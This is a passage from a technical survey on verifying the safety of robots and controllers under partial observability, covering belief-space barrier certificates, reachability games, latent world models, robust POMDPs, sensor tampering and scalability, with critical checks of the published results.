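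The hardware test used a platform that floats on air bearings to imitate weightlessness. After its cameras failed, the platform had to reach a repair station by finding its position from impacts with the walls. The belief had 8,000 particles with at least two coordinates each, or at least 16,000 dimensions, and the filter still ran 50 times a second. In one run, the platform bumped into the top wall, passed through a narrow corridor and bumped again before it reached the station. These runs show that the method is fast enough for a real robot, but they are too few to estimate a failure rate.

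### Checking the guarantees

The conformal bound treats the true state as one more draw alongside the particles, but the filter chooses its action to protect only those particular particles. Suppose a policy pushes a robot into a corner between two walls. The robot's uncertainties in the two directions are independent, and the filter has 99 particles, so a 1% limit requires all 99 to stay clear of both walls. Given enough time, the particle furthest forward in each direction comes arbitrarily close to its wall. The true state is further forward than all 99 particles with probability 1% in each direction, so it ends up past at least one wall with probability 1.99%, about twice the limit.

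The theorem is therefore false as stated, for the same reason that a certificate fitted to samples needs more samples than one chosen in advance. The error is small with thousands of particles and two controls. A separate set of particles that the filter doesn't use when choosing actions would give a valid check.

The particles also have to be independent. Resampling makes many copies of the few particles that fit a precise sensor reading well, and 8,000 particles descended from 50 contain little more information than the 50, which are too few for a 99% bound. Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova acknowledge that independence holds only in the limit of infinitely many particles. If the filter's estimate is badly wrong, there may be no particles near the robot's true position, and ranking the particles cannot reveal this.

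A robot with limited thrust can't be certain to meet even the requirement that the quadratic programme always has a solution. The condition requires an ever stronger push away from the boundary as a particle nears it, and Brownian noise can carry the particle so close that the robot can't push hard enough. This matters little on Lightdark, because it happens only within about a hundredth of a millimetre of the boundary if positions are in metres.

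The safety bound for a whole run is much weaker than the bound for a single interval. If each interval is safe with probability $1-\bar\delta$, the paper multiplies these probabilities over $M$ measurements to get $(1-\bar\delta)^M$. With five measurements a second for ten seconds, $M$ is 50, so 99% per interval guarantees only 61% for the run, and the 90% used on Bumper guarantees 0.5%. In simulation, the robot stayed safe in 98% to 100% of runs on the first two problems and in up to 97% on Bumper, but the theorem doesn't explain these results.

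Multiplying also assumes that earlier safety doesn't make later danger more likely. Adding the risks avoids this assumption and gives 50% instead of 61%, and no guarantee at all for Bumper. To get a total risk $\delta$, the level for each interval should be

$$\bar\delta = 1-(1-\delta)^{1/M},$$

whereas the paper prints $1-\delta^{1/M}$. For a total risk of 5%, the correct value is 0.1%, which takes at least 975 particles. The printed formula gives 5.8%, and the product is then a 5% guarantee of safety instead of 95%.

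*Safety Under Uncertainty* (2023) bounds the risk over an interval in one step, using the distribution of the highest point on a Brownian path. The probability that such a path crosses a given level during an interval is exactly twice the probability that it ends the interval above that level. Adding up the risks of 50 shorter intervals can therefore greatly overestimate the total risk.

All these bounds also assume that no measurement moves the belief from safe to unsafe. The paper reports that this was never observed, but it has no counterpart to the margin in the Gaussian paper.

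The learned function $W$ has its own conditions. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the theorem covers a factor $c$ only if

$$c \ge \frac{1 - 1/W_{\max}}{0.99},$$

where $W_{\max}$ is the largest value of $W$ in the region considered. On Bumper, the authors estimate that localisation with $\eta = 0.1$ takes up to 800 measurements on average, which implies that $W$ starts at about 80. The factor $c$ then has to be at least 0.9975. They tested 0.9, 0.95, 0.99 and 0.9999, so only the last can qualify. For the version with a fixed amount, they tested 2, 1, 0.4 and 0.1, and only 0.1 qualifies. These two settings had the lowest rates of reaching the goal in their groups, 0.74 and 0.82. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the other settings may still work, but the theorem doesn't explain why they do. For $\eta = 0.1$, moreover, 800 measurements would take 160 seconds, and the simulations stopped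 after ten.

The theorem also applies only to the exact optimum, and it assumes that a localised robot stays localised, although motion noise spreads the particles again. A small test with two particles checked a learned $W$ on 10,000 random beliefs. Among the beliefs that were not yet localised, the required decrease held for 98.2% in the first version and 95% in the second. All runs still reached the target set. The paper describes this $W$ as valid over the whole belief space, but its own figures show exceptions.

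### Looking ahead with Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

A barrier filter needs a suitable $h$ from the designer and checks only how $h$ is changing now. *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* computes the best such function by working backwards through a game between the robot and everything it can't control. *Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) applies this method to the physical state $x$ and the belief $b$ together. In its example, a car approaches a person crossing the road who could be a pedestrian or a faster Segway rider. The car updates its belief about the person's type as the person moves.

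Let $g(x)$ be negative in a collision and $\ell(x)$ non-negative once the car has reached its destination. The value of the game satisfies

$$V(x,b) = \min\Bigl\{ g(x),\ \max\bigl\{ \ell(x),\ \max_{u}\min_{a,w,v} V(x^+,b^+) \bigr\}\Bigr\},$$

where $u$ is the car's action, $a$ the person's action, $w$ a disturbance and $v$ the measurement noise. If $V \ge 0$, the car has a strategy that reaches the destination safely whatever the others do. The minimum includes the measurement noise, so the calculation covers the jump in the belief instead of assuming it to be harmless. This requires bounded noise, which excludes the Gaussian sensor of the drone.

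The person may choose only actions that fit a type to which the car currently assigns a probability of at least $\epsilon$. Hu and colleagues call this the inference hypothesis. The car can ignore the Segway's speed while the probability of a Segway is below $\epsilon$, but must account for it again once the probability reaches $\epsilon$. The game therefore includes people who hide their type and cars that move to discover it. In one simulation, the person alternated between the two types' movements, and the car turned left to make the person reveal their type, then passed safely on the other side.

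A version with five variables was small enough to solve accurately on a grid. For a version with 18 variables, the car and an adversarial person were trained against each other by reinforcement learning. The table gives failure rates in 1,000 trials. "Contingency" covers only types above the threshold and doesn't account for future changes in belief.

| Opponent | Most likely type only | Contingency | All types, always | Deception Game |
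|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 variables, within hypothesis | 11% | 3.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 variables, outside hypothesis | 16.4% | 3.7% | 0% | 3.3% |
| 18 variables, within hypothesis | 40.7% | 31.2% | 22.3% | 5.7% |
| 18 variables, outside hypothesis | 62.5% | 51.3% | 8.1% | 36.4% |

The exact solution met the theorem's guarantee and took 4.7 seconds on average, compared with 6.3 when always guarding against every type. Its advantage over the contingency method nearly disappeared outside the theorem's hypothesis, when the person could act like a type with a probability as low as 5%, below the 20% threshold. In the larger problem, the learned policy failed in 5.7% of trials even within the hypothesis, and Hu and colleagues state that they cannot give theoretical guarantees for learned solutions. The cautious policy failed less often against the unrestricted adversary, but it didn't complete the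 task in 84% of those trials.

They also trained a policy for a 200-dimensional problem, in which a neural network that predicts traffic replaces Bayes' rule. Eight dimensions are physical, and the other 192 describe 64 predicted actions. That test covered a single road intersection.

### Hazards that a learned state leaves out

The methods so far rely on a designer to choose the state variables. Some robots learn them from camera images instead. A *world model* is a network that compresses observations into a latent state $y$, a list of numbers without assigned meanings, and predicts how actions change it. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) adds a classifier $l(y)$ that is negative in failures such as spills, and solves

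$$V(y) = \min\bigl\{ l(y),\ \max_a V(y') \bigr\},$$

where $y'$ is the predicted next latent state. The filter allows an action if the resulting value is high enough and otherwise takes the safest one. One of the latent states in the paper has 544 dimensions, so reinforcement learning again replaces an exact solution. In *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025), a user can also specify the failure at run time with an image.

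A Bayesian belief about a pan's temperature becomes wider when nothing measures the temperature, and a safety filter can respond to that growing uncertainty. A latent state learned from images is not necessarily a belief in this sense, and may contain no information about temperature at all. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) tests this with a robot arm holding a pan of wax on a hotplate. The filter had to lift the pan before the wax exceeded 72°C. It succeeded in all 20 trials with both an ordinary and an infrared camera, but failed in 85% of trials with only the ordinary camera.

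Their second task involved an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The camera could show a spill but not whether one was about to happen. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model assigned a failure probability below 0.2 to more than half of the movements that caused a spill. A model that also used a touch sensor made this mistake once.

Classification accuracy can hide such gaps. On the wax task, a simple classifier using only camera images was right 87% of the time, mostly because safe images were more common. Its accuracy averaged over the safe and unsafe classes was 63%. Kim and colleagues instead estimate how much of the uncertainty about safety an observation removes. On the wax task, the camera removed 22% and the infrared camera 80%. On the rice task, the camera removed 96%, because it can recognise a spill that has already happened. Finding the second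 kind of gap therefore requires running the model forward and comparing its predictions with what happened. On the wax task, the camera-only model wrongly predicted a failure in 15% of these comparisons, including one in which the robot was lifting the pan away from the heat. A filter using that prediction would be unlikely to choose lifting.

The additional sensor is used only during training, so that the latent state learns to represent hidden quantities, such as temperature, that the camera shows indirectly. To handle unpredictable failures, the filter's level of caution is calibrated against the model's past errors. Both changes made the robot safer with only a camera at run time, but more conservative.

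Two other papers address errors in the predicted futures. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) accounts for the model's uncertainty in situations unlike its training data, and *When World Models Lie* (2026) adapts the safety analysis when the model's predictions are wrong.

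## Wrong models and manipulated observations

Every guarantee so far assumes that the computed belief is the true posterior, the correct probability of each hidden state given the record. This holds only if the *filter*, the program that updates the belief, uses the right starting belief and the right transition and observation probabilities. The error from a wrong starting belief can fade, as the section on stability showed, but wrong transition or observation probabilities add a new error at every step.

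### A correct certificate for a failing pump

The pump's filter assumes that the sensor reads alarm in 80% of faulty hours. If the sensor wears out and detects only 30% of faults, or gets stuck and always reads quiet, the filter still uses the 80% figure. The table gives the fault probability after a run of quiet hours, starting from a working pump.

| Quiet hours | Computed belief | True value, 30% detection | True value, stuck sensor |
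|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.012 | 0.039 | 0.050 |
| 5 | 0.015 | 0.125 | 0.226 |
| 10 | 0.015 | 0.163 | 0.401 |
| 20 | 0.015 | 0.181 | 0.642 |
| 45 | 0.015 | 0.184 | 0.901 |

The earlier proof that the computed belief never exceeds 0.9 still holds with a stuck sensor, because the belief never rises above 0.016. The operator therefore never orders a repair, and after 45 hours the pump is faulty with probability 0.90. The bound of 0.525 on the average fault probability fails after 15 hours.

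The readings alone may not be enough to detect a faulty sensor. Ten quiet hours in a row have a probability of 21% under the filter's model and 25% with the worn sensor. A stuck sensor is easier to notice, since 45 quiet hours have a probability of about 1 in 1,100 under the model. The filter can compute the probability under its model by multiplying the denominators it already calculates for Bayes' rule.

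*Belief-State Engine* (2026), which attaches a belief tracker to a language model, states that no guarantee holds if the model is outright misspecified. If the model is only uncertain, the paper suggests treating the unknown probabilities as hidden variables too. For the pump, the filter could start with a 1% probability that the sensor is permanently stuck. After 33 quiet hours, its fault probability would reach 0.52, triggering a repair. If the sensor really is stuck, the pump is by then faulty with probability 0.82, so the repair still happens, but late. This enlarges the belief from two states to four. With continuous unknowns, the exact update is usually intractable.

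### How errors accumulate

*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) splits the belief error at each step into three parts: the error in the observation model, the error in the transition model, and what remains of earlier errors. If the new error at each step is at most $\eta$ and the filter shrinks old errors by a factor $\kappa < 1$, the total never exceeds

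$$\eta + \kappa\eta + \kappa^2\eta + \dots = \frac{\eta}{1-\kappa}.$$

For the viewer, the Hilbert metric gives a numerical bound on the filter's error. Suppose each true likelihood differs from the filter's by a factor of at most 1.05 in either direction. One observation then adds at most $2\log 1.05 \approx 0.098$ to the distance between the two beliefs. With the contraction factor of 0.764, the distance never exceeds 0.414. A Hilbert distance of $h$ changes the odds of any set of states by a factor of at most $e^h$, here 1.51. The computed probability of high interest is at most 0.900, so the true posterior probability is at most 0.932, on every record and under every policy. If the transition probabilities also have errors of the same relative size, the bound on the distance doubles and the limit on the true posterior probability rises to 0.954.

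For a running pump, the contraction factor is 1, and this bound grows without limit. The 2026 paper's own bound also accounts for forgetting from the sensor, but it holds only on average at a given time. *Sensitivity to Information Channel and Model Perturbations in Partially Observable Stochastic Control* (2025) instead bounds the loss in expected performance. Its results cover a controller that runs an approximate model's filter from an incorrect starting belief.

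### Probabilities that lie in intervals

A designer who can't measure a probability exactly may still be able to bound it. In their 2018 paper on uncertain POMDPs, Ahmadi and colleagues collect the unknown probabilities in a vector $\theta$, which lies in a set $\Theta$ given by intervals. The update becomes $b_t = f_a(b_{t-1},\theta,z_t)$, and the third barrier condition becomes

$$B\bigl(t, f_a(b,\theta,z)\bigr) \le B(t-1,b) \quad \text{for every } \theta \in \Theta,$$

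as well as for every belief, action and possible observation.

Polytope methods extend in the same way. If only the likelihoods or only the transition probabilities are uncertain, the matrix $M_{a,z}$ is linear in $\theta$. Updating every corner of the polytope with every extreme value of $\theta$ then gives points whose convex hull contains all possible next beliefs. For the viewer with likelihoods uncertain by 5%, repeating this calculation shows that the true probability of high interest is at most 0.911, a tighter bound than the 0.932 from contraction.

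The paper's sum-of-squares programme has a sign error in the term that restricts $\theta$ to its interval. As printed, the programme enforces the barrier condition at the ends of the interval and outside it, but not necessarily inside. Changing the minus sign to a plus fixes this. The error is harmless for certificates of degree one, because the condition is then linear in $\theta$ and checking the ends is enough.

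### Two models, two beliefs

The interval condition follows one belief, updated with one $\theta$. In a deployed system, the filter uses its assumed value $\hat\theta$, while nature uses the true value $\theta$. The same readings therefore produce two beliefs:

$$\hat b_t = f_a(\hat b_{t-1},\hat\theta,z_t), \qquad b_t = f_a(b_{t-1},\theta,z_t), \qquad a = \pi(\hat b_{t-1}).$$

The policy acts on $\hat b$, and the real risk is in $b$.

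Under arbitrary switching, the certificate covers the true posterior for every $\theta$ in the interval and every sequence of actions, including the sequence that a badly informed policy chooses. But if the proof relies on a given policy, it may check the wrong action.

The pump example shows how such a proof fails. Suppose the detection rate can be anywhere between 0.3 and 0.8. If the same belief determines the action and measures the risk, the interval from 0 to 0.9 is invariant for every rate in that range. Now suppose the filter assumes a rate of 0.8, the true rate is 0.3, and the sensor repeats the pattern alarm, quiet, quiet. At the alarm in the thirteenth hour, the computed belief is 0.495, so the operator keeps the pump running, even though the true posterior is 0.908, above the 0.9 limit that the proof seemed to guarantee.

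A valid certificate for this policy is a function of both beliefs. It must be positive wherever $b$ is unsafe and must not rise when both updates happen together. Including both beliefs doubles the dimension of the certificate's domain, from two to four for the viewer. The designer must also decide what the filter does with a reading that has zero probability under its model.

### The Mars rover study

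Ahmadi and colleagues tested their method on a rover in a four-by-four grid with two rocks. The locations of the rover and the rocks are known, but not whether each rock is good or bad. Sampling a good rock earns 10 points and sampling a bad one loses 10, so the rover first checks the rocks with a noisy long-range sensor. Reaching the right edge of the grid also earns 10 points. A sand dune lies along the bottom, and the probability of slipping there must stay below 10%.

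In the experiments, rock 1 is good and rock 2 is bad. One policy checks the rocks from the starting position, where the probability of a correct reading lies between 0.1 and 0.2. Another moves closer first, which raises the interval to between 0.32 and 0.42. Each policy was designed for the upper end of its interval. The table gives lower bounds on the belief in the correct rock types for certificates of degree one to three, next to the worst-case values from PRISM and Storm.

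| Belief bounded | Correct readings | Step | Degree 1 | Degree 2 | Degree 3 | PRISM and Storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both types | 0.1 to 0.2 | 10 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Both types | 0.1 to 0.2 | 20 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| Rock 1 good | 0.32 to 0.42 | 10 | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Rock 2 bad | 0.32 to 0.42 | 20 | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.94 |

The bounds improve with the degree and stay below the model checkers' values, but they can't be the theorem's guarantees, which hold for every record. A noisy sensor can give the rover a misleading reading every time. Since the rocks never change type, more misleading readings only lower the belief in the truth. The lowest belief over all records therefore cannot rise from 0.61 at step 10 to 0.84 at step 20. These values are more likely to be averages over records, which the barrier conditions don't address.

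The intervals are also odd because they make the distant sensor more informative than the close one, although the paper's premise is that accuracy falls with distance. A two-valued sensor ("good" or "bad") that is wrong at least 80% of the time is quite informative, because the filter can reverse each reading.

### Robust POMDPs since 2024

A model with uncertain probabilities is often called a *robust POMDP*. Bovy, Suilen and colleagues (2024), in *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability*, showed that its meaning depends on when nature chooses those probabilities. In their example, a delivery drone has an unknown drift that stays the same for the whole flight if a dented blade causes it, but changes if wind does. The fixed and changing versions have the same optimal value under standard assumptions when the controller sees the state, but can differ under partial observability.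 It can also matter whether nature chooses before or after seeing the controller's action. The interval condition for barrier certificates allows a new $\theta$ at every step, so it also covers the dented blade, though perhaps with a looser bound than necessary.

*Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Latha, Reji and colleagues, 2026) proves that robust POMDPs with changing probabilities are equivalent to games between two players with limited information. The conversion takes polynomial time in both directions, so results about the games also apply to robust POMDPs. Deciding whether some policy stays safe with certainty is EXPTIME-complete, which means the worst cases take exponential time. No algorithm can decide in general whether some policy stays safe with at least a given probability. When both players see the state, the certainty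 question takes linear time to decide and the probability question becomes decidable. *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also reports polynomial-time model checking for fully observed models with interval probabilities.

Checking a fixed policy can be much easier than finding one. In *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026) ask how far a sensor's probabilities can drift before the value of a finite-state controller falls by more than a chosen amount. They let every observation probability change by up to $\delta$ and compute the worst value. Increasing $\delta$ never improves this value, so bisection finds the largest acceptable $\delta$. The controller responds to readings without using a model, so the calculation tracks only the true state and the current memory node, which avoids the problem of two beliefs.

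The tolerance varies greatly between problems. In Tiger, where an agent listens for a tiger behind one of two doors before opening one, the policy loses 5% of its value at $\delta = 0.0031$ and 25% at $\delta = 0.0149$. On a rock-sampling benchmark, the loss reaches 25% at $\delta = 0.71$, and no error in the sensor model can reduce the value by more than 35%.

A quality-control example compares two policies with the same error rate of about 1 in 100. The first relies on an inspection machine that is 99% accurate. The second is designed to allow for a machine that is only 90% accurate, and it tolerates much more sensor error than the first over most of the range.

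The calculation takes polynomial time if the drift may depend on the controller's memory, and it handled a model with 16,385 states in 31 minutes. If the drift must stay fixed, the known bound on the running time is exponential, and the program ran out of memory on a Tiger problem with 14 states. The answer for a changing drift is also safe for a fixed one, because a fixed drift is a special case of a changing one. In a small rover example, the acceptable drift for a 10% loss was 0.101 when the drift could change and 0.108 when it was fixed.

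### Falsified readings

Worst-case certificates cover every possible sequence of observations, including any an attacker chooses, so an attacker who controls the pump's sensor can't push the computed belief above 0.9. But the certificates bound only the belief. If the attacker always reports quiet, the observations are the same as those from the stuck sensor in the first table. The belief stays near 0.015 while the pump fails, and the certificate remains correct.

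The attacker may need to control only some of the readings. If the attacker replaces two of every three readings with quiet, a belief that starts at zero doesn't reach 0.5 until the nineteenth hour, even if every genuine reading is an alarm.

*Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-based Control* (2019) measures how much an estimator's average error grows when the sensor's noise changes, whether from modelling errors or tampering. It describes the usual adversarial attack, by contrast, as a small, deliberate change to one observation, such as the pixels of an image. The trade-off between accuracy and robustness appears even in a single position reading. If the variance of the estimate is 0.3 and that of the sensor noise is 0.1, the Kalman filter gives the reading a weight of 0.75 and reports a new variance of 0.075. If tampering has raised the noise variance to 1, the actual mean squared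 error is 0.58, which is worse than the 0.3 from ignoring the reading. With a weight of 0.5, the error would be 0.10 without tampering and 0.33 with it.

For policies with memory, an attacker might also time false readings to exploit what the policy remembers. The changing drift in the paper by Kraske and colleagues models such an attacker but limits how far each probability can move. In their small rover example with $\delta = 0.1$, letting the attacker know the memory node lowers the worst-case value only from 0.852 to 0.847. The same analysis applies to a controller extracted from a recurrent network. It doesn't cover an attacker who can choose any reading, or one who introduces readings that the original model rules out.

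A guarantee that holds under arbitrary false readings can't depend on the readings. The linear supermartingale certificates meet this condition because their inequalities contain no observations. The earlier limit of 0.586 on the probability that the viewer's interest becomes high within five steps therefore holds even if an attacker who sees the hidden state falsifies every count of likes. For the pump, if the operator makes a repair every tenth hour regardless of the readings, in addition to any repairs triggered by the belief, the fault probability never exceeds 0.40. False alarms can only add repairs, which don't harm the pump. Both guarantees still require the true transition probabilities to match the model.

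### What an observer can infer

In privacy verification, the belief is an intruder's, and the total probability that the intruder assigns to the secret states must never exceed a limit $\gamma$. Ahmadi and colleagues reject averages over time as a measure of privacy because an average can hide a moment when the intruder is nearly certain that the system is in a secret state.

Their example is a company whose stock is normal, low or high. Low and high are the secret states, because a supplier who knew them could manipulate prices. The intruder knows the full model and sees which of two purchase quantities the company orders. For this intruder, they report a certificate for $\gamma = 0.85$ and say 0.42 was the lowest limit they could certify. In a second version, the intruder also sees whether the interval between purchases is short or long. The lowest limits they report for this version are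 as follows.

| Degree of certificate | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported limit $\gamma$ | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Time in seconds | 5.4 | 8.4 | 12.0 | 18.4 | 27.1 |

These limits don't hold. The printed starting probabilities are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, which sum to 0.5. If the probabilities summed to one, the two secret states would have a combined probability of at least 0.65 after any purchase, so 0.42 is impossible. That figure makes sense only out of a total of 0.5, which would correspond to a limit of 0.84. When the starting probabilities are doubled so that they sum to one, the intruder's belief in the secret states peaks at 0.803.

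In the second version, Bayes' rule normalises the belief, so the faulty starting total has no effect after the first reading. One order of the second quantity followed by a long interval raises the belief in the secret states to 0.916, and repeating this raises it to 0.939. The belief therefore exceeds every limit in the table within two steps. The likely cause is that the paper's barrier conditions don't require the inequality to hold for every observation. The printed certificate of degree two is also positive at every belief, but it must be negative at the starting belief.

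Updating the three corners of the simplex for both orders and both intervals shows that the belief in the secret states never exceeds 0.963 after any update. Seeing the purchase intervals therefore raises the intruder's highest possible confidence from 0.80 to between 0.94 and 0.963. Another source of information, such as a view of the company's warehouse, would require a new calculation.

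## What happens in high-dimensional belief spaces

The viewer's belief has two dimensions and the pump's has one. A site with ten pumps, each either working or faulty, has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ hidden states, so its belief has 1,023 dimensions. Each additional pump doubles the number of states, so a single belief takes up 8 megabytes with twenty pumps and almost 9 terabytes with forty. Verification usually becomes impractical well before that, because a proof has to cover a whole region of beliefs, though how soon depends on the method.

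### Counting the work

A grid in steps of 0.1 contains every belief whose entries are multiples of 0.1. There are $\binom{n+9}{10}$ ways to distribute ten units of 0.1 probability among $n$ states, which gives 66 grid points for three states and about 3.3 million for 16.

For a polynomial certificate of degree $d$, clearing the denominators gives an inequality of degree $2d$. The sum-of-squares test then needs a matrix with one row for each monomial of degree at most $d$. Ahmadi and Majumdar (2017), in *DSOS and SDSOS Optimization*, give the number of these monomials as $\binom{v+d}{d}$ for $v$ variables. (This is Amir Ali Ahmadi, not the Mohamadreza Ahmadi who worked on belief certificates.) A belief has $v = n-1$ free variables, so a quadratic certificate needs a matrix of side

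$$\binom{n+1}{2} = \frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

for each action and observation. With 1,000 states, one such matrix has 125 billion distinct entries and fills a terabyte.

Hamilton-Jacobi solvers usually work on a rectangular grid. With 11 points along each of the $n-1$ belief dimensions, the grid has $11^{n-1}$ points, most of which are not beliefs because their entries add up to more than one. For $n = 16$ states, only 3.3 million of the $4 \times 10^{15}$ points are beliefs. A solver could keep only those, but it would still need all of them for every grid point of the robot's physical state.

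A neural network policy adds its own boundaries. $m$ flat boundaries divide a $k$-dimensional space into at most $\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{m}{i}$ pieces. The table compares these counts with those of other methods for a model with two actions and three observations.

| Quantity | 3 states | 16 states | 100 states | 1,000 states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updated corners after one step | 18 | 96 | 600 | 6,000 |
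| Inequalities for a linear supermartingale certificate | 6 | 32 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Side of each matrix for a quadratic barrier certificate | 6 | 136 | 5,050 | 500,500 |
| Beliefs ten steps after a single start, any actions | 60 million | 60 million | 60 million | 60 million |
| Simplex grid in steps of 0.1 | 66 | 3.3 million | $4 \times 10^{13}$ | $3 \times 10^{23}$ |
| Rectangular Hamilton-Jacobi grid, same spacing | 121 | $4 \times 10^{15}$ | $10^{103}$ | $10^{1040}$ |
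| Pieces from one layer of 64 ReLU units, at most | 2,081 | $2 \times 10^{14}$ | $2 \times 10^{19}$ | $2 \times 10^{19}$ |

The number of beliefs after ten steps doesn't depend on the number of states, because the tree branches only on actions and observations. Listing beliefs may therefore work for a short deadline and a known start, even in a model where every grid fails. The network's count stops growing because 64 units have only $2^{64}$ patterns of zero and positive outputs.

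The two methods that need the least computation scale linearly with the number of states, but both are coarse. A linear supermartingale certificate ignores the sensor and limits only the average risk. The corner bound holds for every record but ignores the starting belief. For example, suppose a robot in a corridor of 100 cells tries to move one cell at a time, succeeds with probability 0.9, and has an uninformative sensor. One corner of the belief simplex represents certainty that the robot is next to a forbidden cell, and one step from there takes it into that cell with probability 0.9. The one-step bound is therefore at least 0.9, even for a robot that starts 50 cells away and moves for only 20 steps. Repeating the update tightens the bound, but the number of corners grows sixfold with each step and, with 100 states, reaches 6 billion after ten steps.

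Checking a given invariant set is much easier than finding one. If the set is a polytope and one of its sides is $g \cdot b = h$, then to show that no run crosses this side, it is enough to maximise $(g - h\mathbf{1})^\top M_{a,z}\, b$ over the polytope for each action and observation and confirm that the maximum is never positive. Each maximisation is a linear programme with $n$ unknowns and does not require a list of the polytope's corners. A polytope defined by 50 inequalities over 1,000 states needs 300 such programmes, which is a routine computation. However, the viewer's two inequalities came from inspecting the limit under repeated $z_3$, and nobody can guess suitable inequalities that way for hundreds of states.

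### Cheaper tests for polynomials

Requiring the matrix to have no negative eigenvalues is what makes a sum-of-squares search computationally demanding. Ahmadi and Majumdar replace this requirement with stricter ones that are easier to compute. A polynomial is *DSOS* if it has a matrix in which every diagonal entry is at least as large as the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. Finding such a matrix requires only linear programming. A polynomial is *SDSOS* if it has a matrix that meets this condition after a suitable rescaling of the monomials. Finding one requires second-order cone programming, which still takes much less computation than semidefinite programming.

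Every DSOS polynomial is SDSOS, and every SDSOS polynomial is a sum of squares, so a certificate found in this way is valid. However, the search may miss certificates. For example, $x^2 + 4xy + 5y^2 = (x+2y)^2 + y^2$ is SDSOS but not DSOS, and $(x+y+z)^2$ is neither, although it is a square. *A Survey of Recent Scalability Improvements for Semidefinite Programming* (2019) describes the solutions as feasible but possibly suboptimal.

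How much the stricter tests weaken the results depends on the problem. The table gives results that Ahmadi and Majumdar obtained on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. The first three rows are lower bounds on a random degree-four polynomial over the unit sphere, where higher is better. The pendulum rows are for the search for a stability certificate. The last row is an upper bound on the price of a financial option, where lower is better.

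| Problem | Sum of squares | SDSOS | DSOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere, 10 variables | −1.92 | −5.05 | −5.31 |
| Sphere, 25 variables | −3.71 in 1,069 s | −25.79 in 9 s | −26.45 in 16 s |
| Sphere, 70 variables | Out of memory | −176.89 in 295 s | −178.23 in 343 s |
| Pendulum, 12 variables | 1,527 s | 26 s | 10 s |
| Pendulum, 22 variables | Out of memory | 1,276 s | 823 s |
| Option on 50 assets | 18.76 in 2,503 s | 19.42 in 24 s | 252.24 in 12 s |

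On the option problem, SDSOS is 100 times faster than the sum-of-squares method, and its bound is 3.5% higher. On the sphere with 25 variables, the sum-of-squares bound is exact, and the bounds that are faster to compute are about seven times as far from zero. In a safety proof, a gap that large would probably prevent the search from finding a certificate.

For the 12-variable pendulum, Ahmadi and Majumdar call the stable region found by SDSOS only slightly more conservative than the one found by the full sum-of-squares method. They measure this by the twelfth root of the volume ratio, which is 0.79, so the SDSOS region has only $0.79^{12}$, or about 6%, of the volume of the sum-of-squares region. SDSOS also produced a balancing controller for a humanoid robot with 30 variables in 22.5 minutes, a problem too large for the full method.

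A limit of 25 variables allows four pumps, which have 16 hidden states, and a limit of 70 allows six pumps, which have 64. Newer computers would raise both limits, but each extra pump roughly quadruples the number of rows and columns in the matrix. If every pump has its own sensor, each extra pump also doubles the number of possible joint readings, and each reading adds a condition. The machine-teaching search in *Control Theory Meets POMDPs* already used DSOS at 16 hidden states and degree two.

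The entries of a belief are never negative, which makes an even simpler test possible. Write the condition so that every term has the same degree, which is always possible because the entries of a belief sum to one. A theorem by Pólya states that if such a polynomial is positive on the whole simplex, then multiplying it by $(b(q_1) + \dots + b(q_n))^r$ for a large enough $r$ makes every coefficient positive. Non-negative coefficients are enough for a proof. For two states,

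$$\bigl(b_1^2 - b_1 b_2 + b_2^2\bigr)(b_1 + b_2) = b_1^3 + b_2^3,$$

so one multiplication removes the negative coefficient and proves that the polynomial is never negative on the simplex.

Ahmadi and Majumdar use Pólya's theorem to show that repeated multiplication also makes DSOS succeed for any positive polynomial whose variables appear only in even powers. Belief conditions take this form if we replace each $b(q)$ with $x_q^2$. Some positive polynomials without this form never become SDSOS, no matter how many times the program multiplies them.

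Both results need the condition to be strictly positive, but barrier conditions often hold with equality at some beliefs, such as those where an observation is impossible. The number of coefficients also grows quickly, from 4.4 million for a quadratic certificate with 100 states to 92 million after one multiplication.

*Control Theory Meets POMDPs* suggests sparsity as another way to reduce the computation. If each term of a polynomial links only a few variables, a solver may be able to replace the large matrix with several small ones. Many models have sparse transition matrices, because each state leads to only a few others. But the denominator of the belief update sums contributions from every state where the observation is possible, and multiplying by it links nearly all the variables.

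Conditions that only compare the probabilities of states avoid this problem. The viewer's inequality $b(q_2) \ge 0.109\, b(q_3)$ holds for a belief exactly when it holds for the unnormalised belief, so checking it for the next belief needs no denominator. The drawback is that the certificate has to consist of such comparisons.

### Beliefs split into factors

If twenty pumps and their sensors are independent, twenty fault probabilities describe the belief exactly, instead of one probability for each of about a million combinations of faults. A shared alarm ends this independence. Once it sounds, learning that one pump is faulty makes faults in the others less likely, because that fault explains the alarm. *Tractable Inference for Complex Stochastic Processes* (Boyen and Koller, 2013) gives an example in which variables that start out independent and have few direct connections all become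 correlated by the third time step, or after two steps if there is an observation.

Boyen and Koller return the belief to factored form at every step. They update it by Bayes' rule, compute each part's marginal distribution, and multiply these marginals together as if the parts were independent. An algorithm based on the network's structure does this without writing out the full belief. They tested the method on models of a water purification plant and freeway traffic, and report that it was orders of magnitude faster than exact updating with little loss of accuracy.

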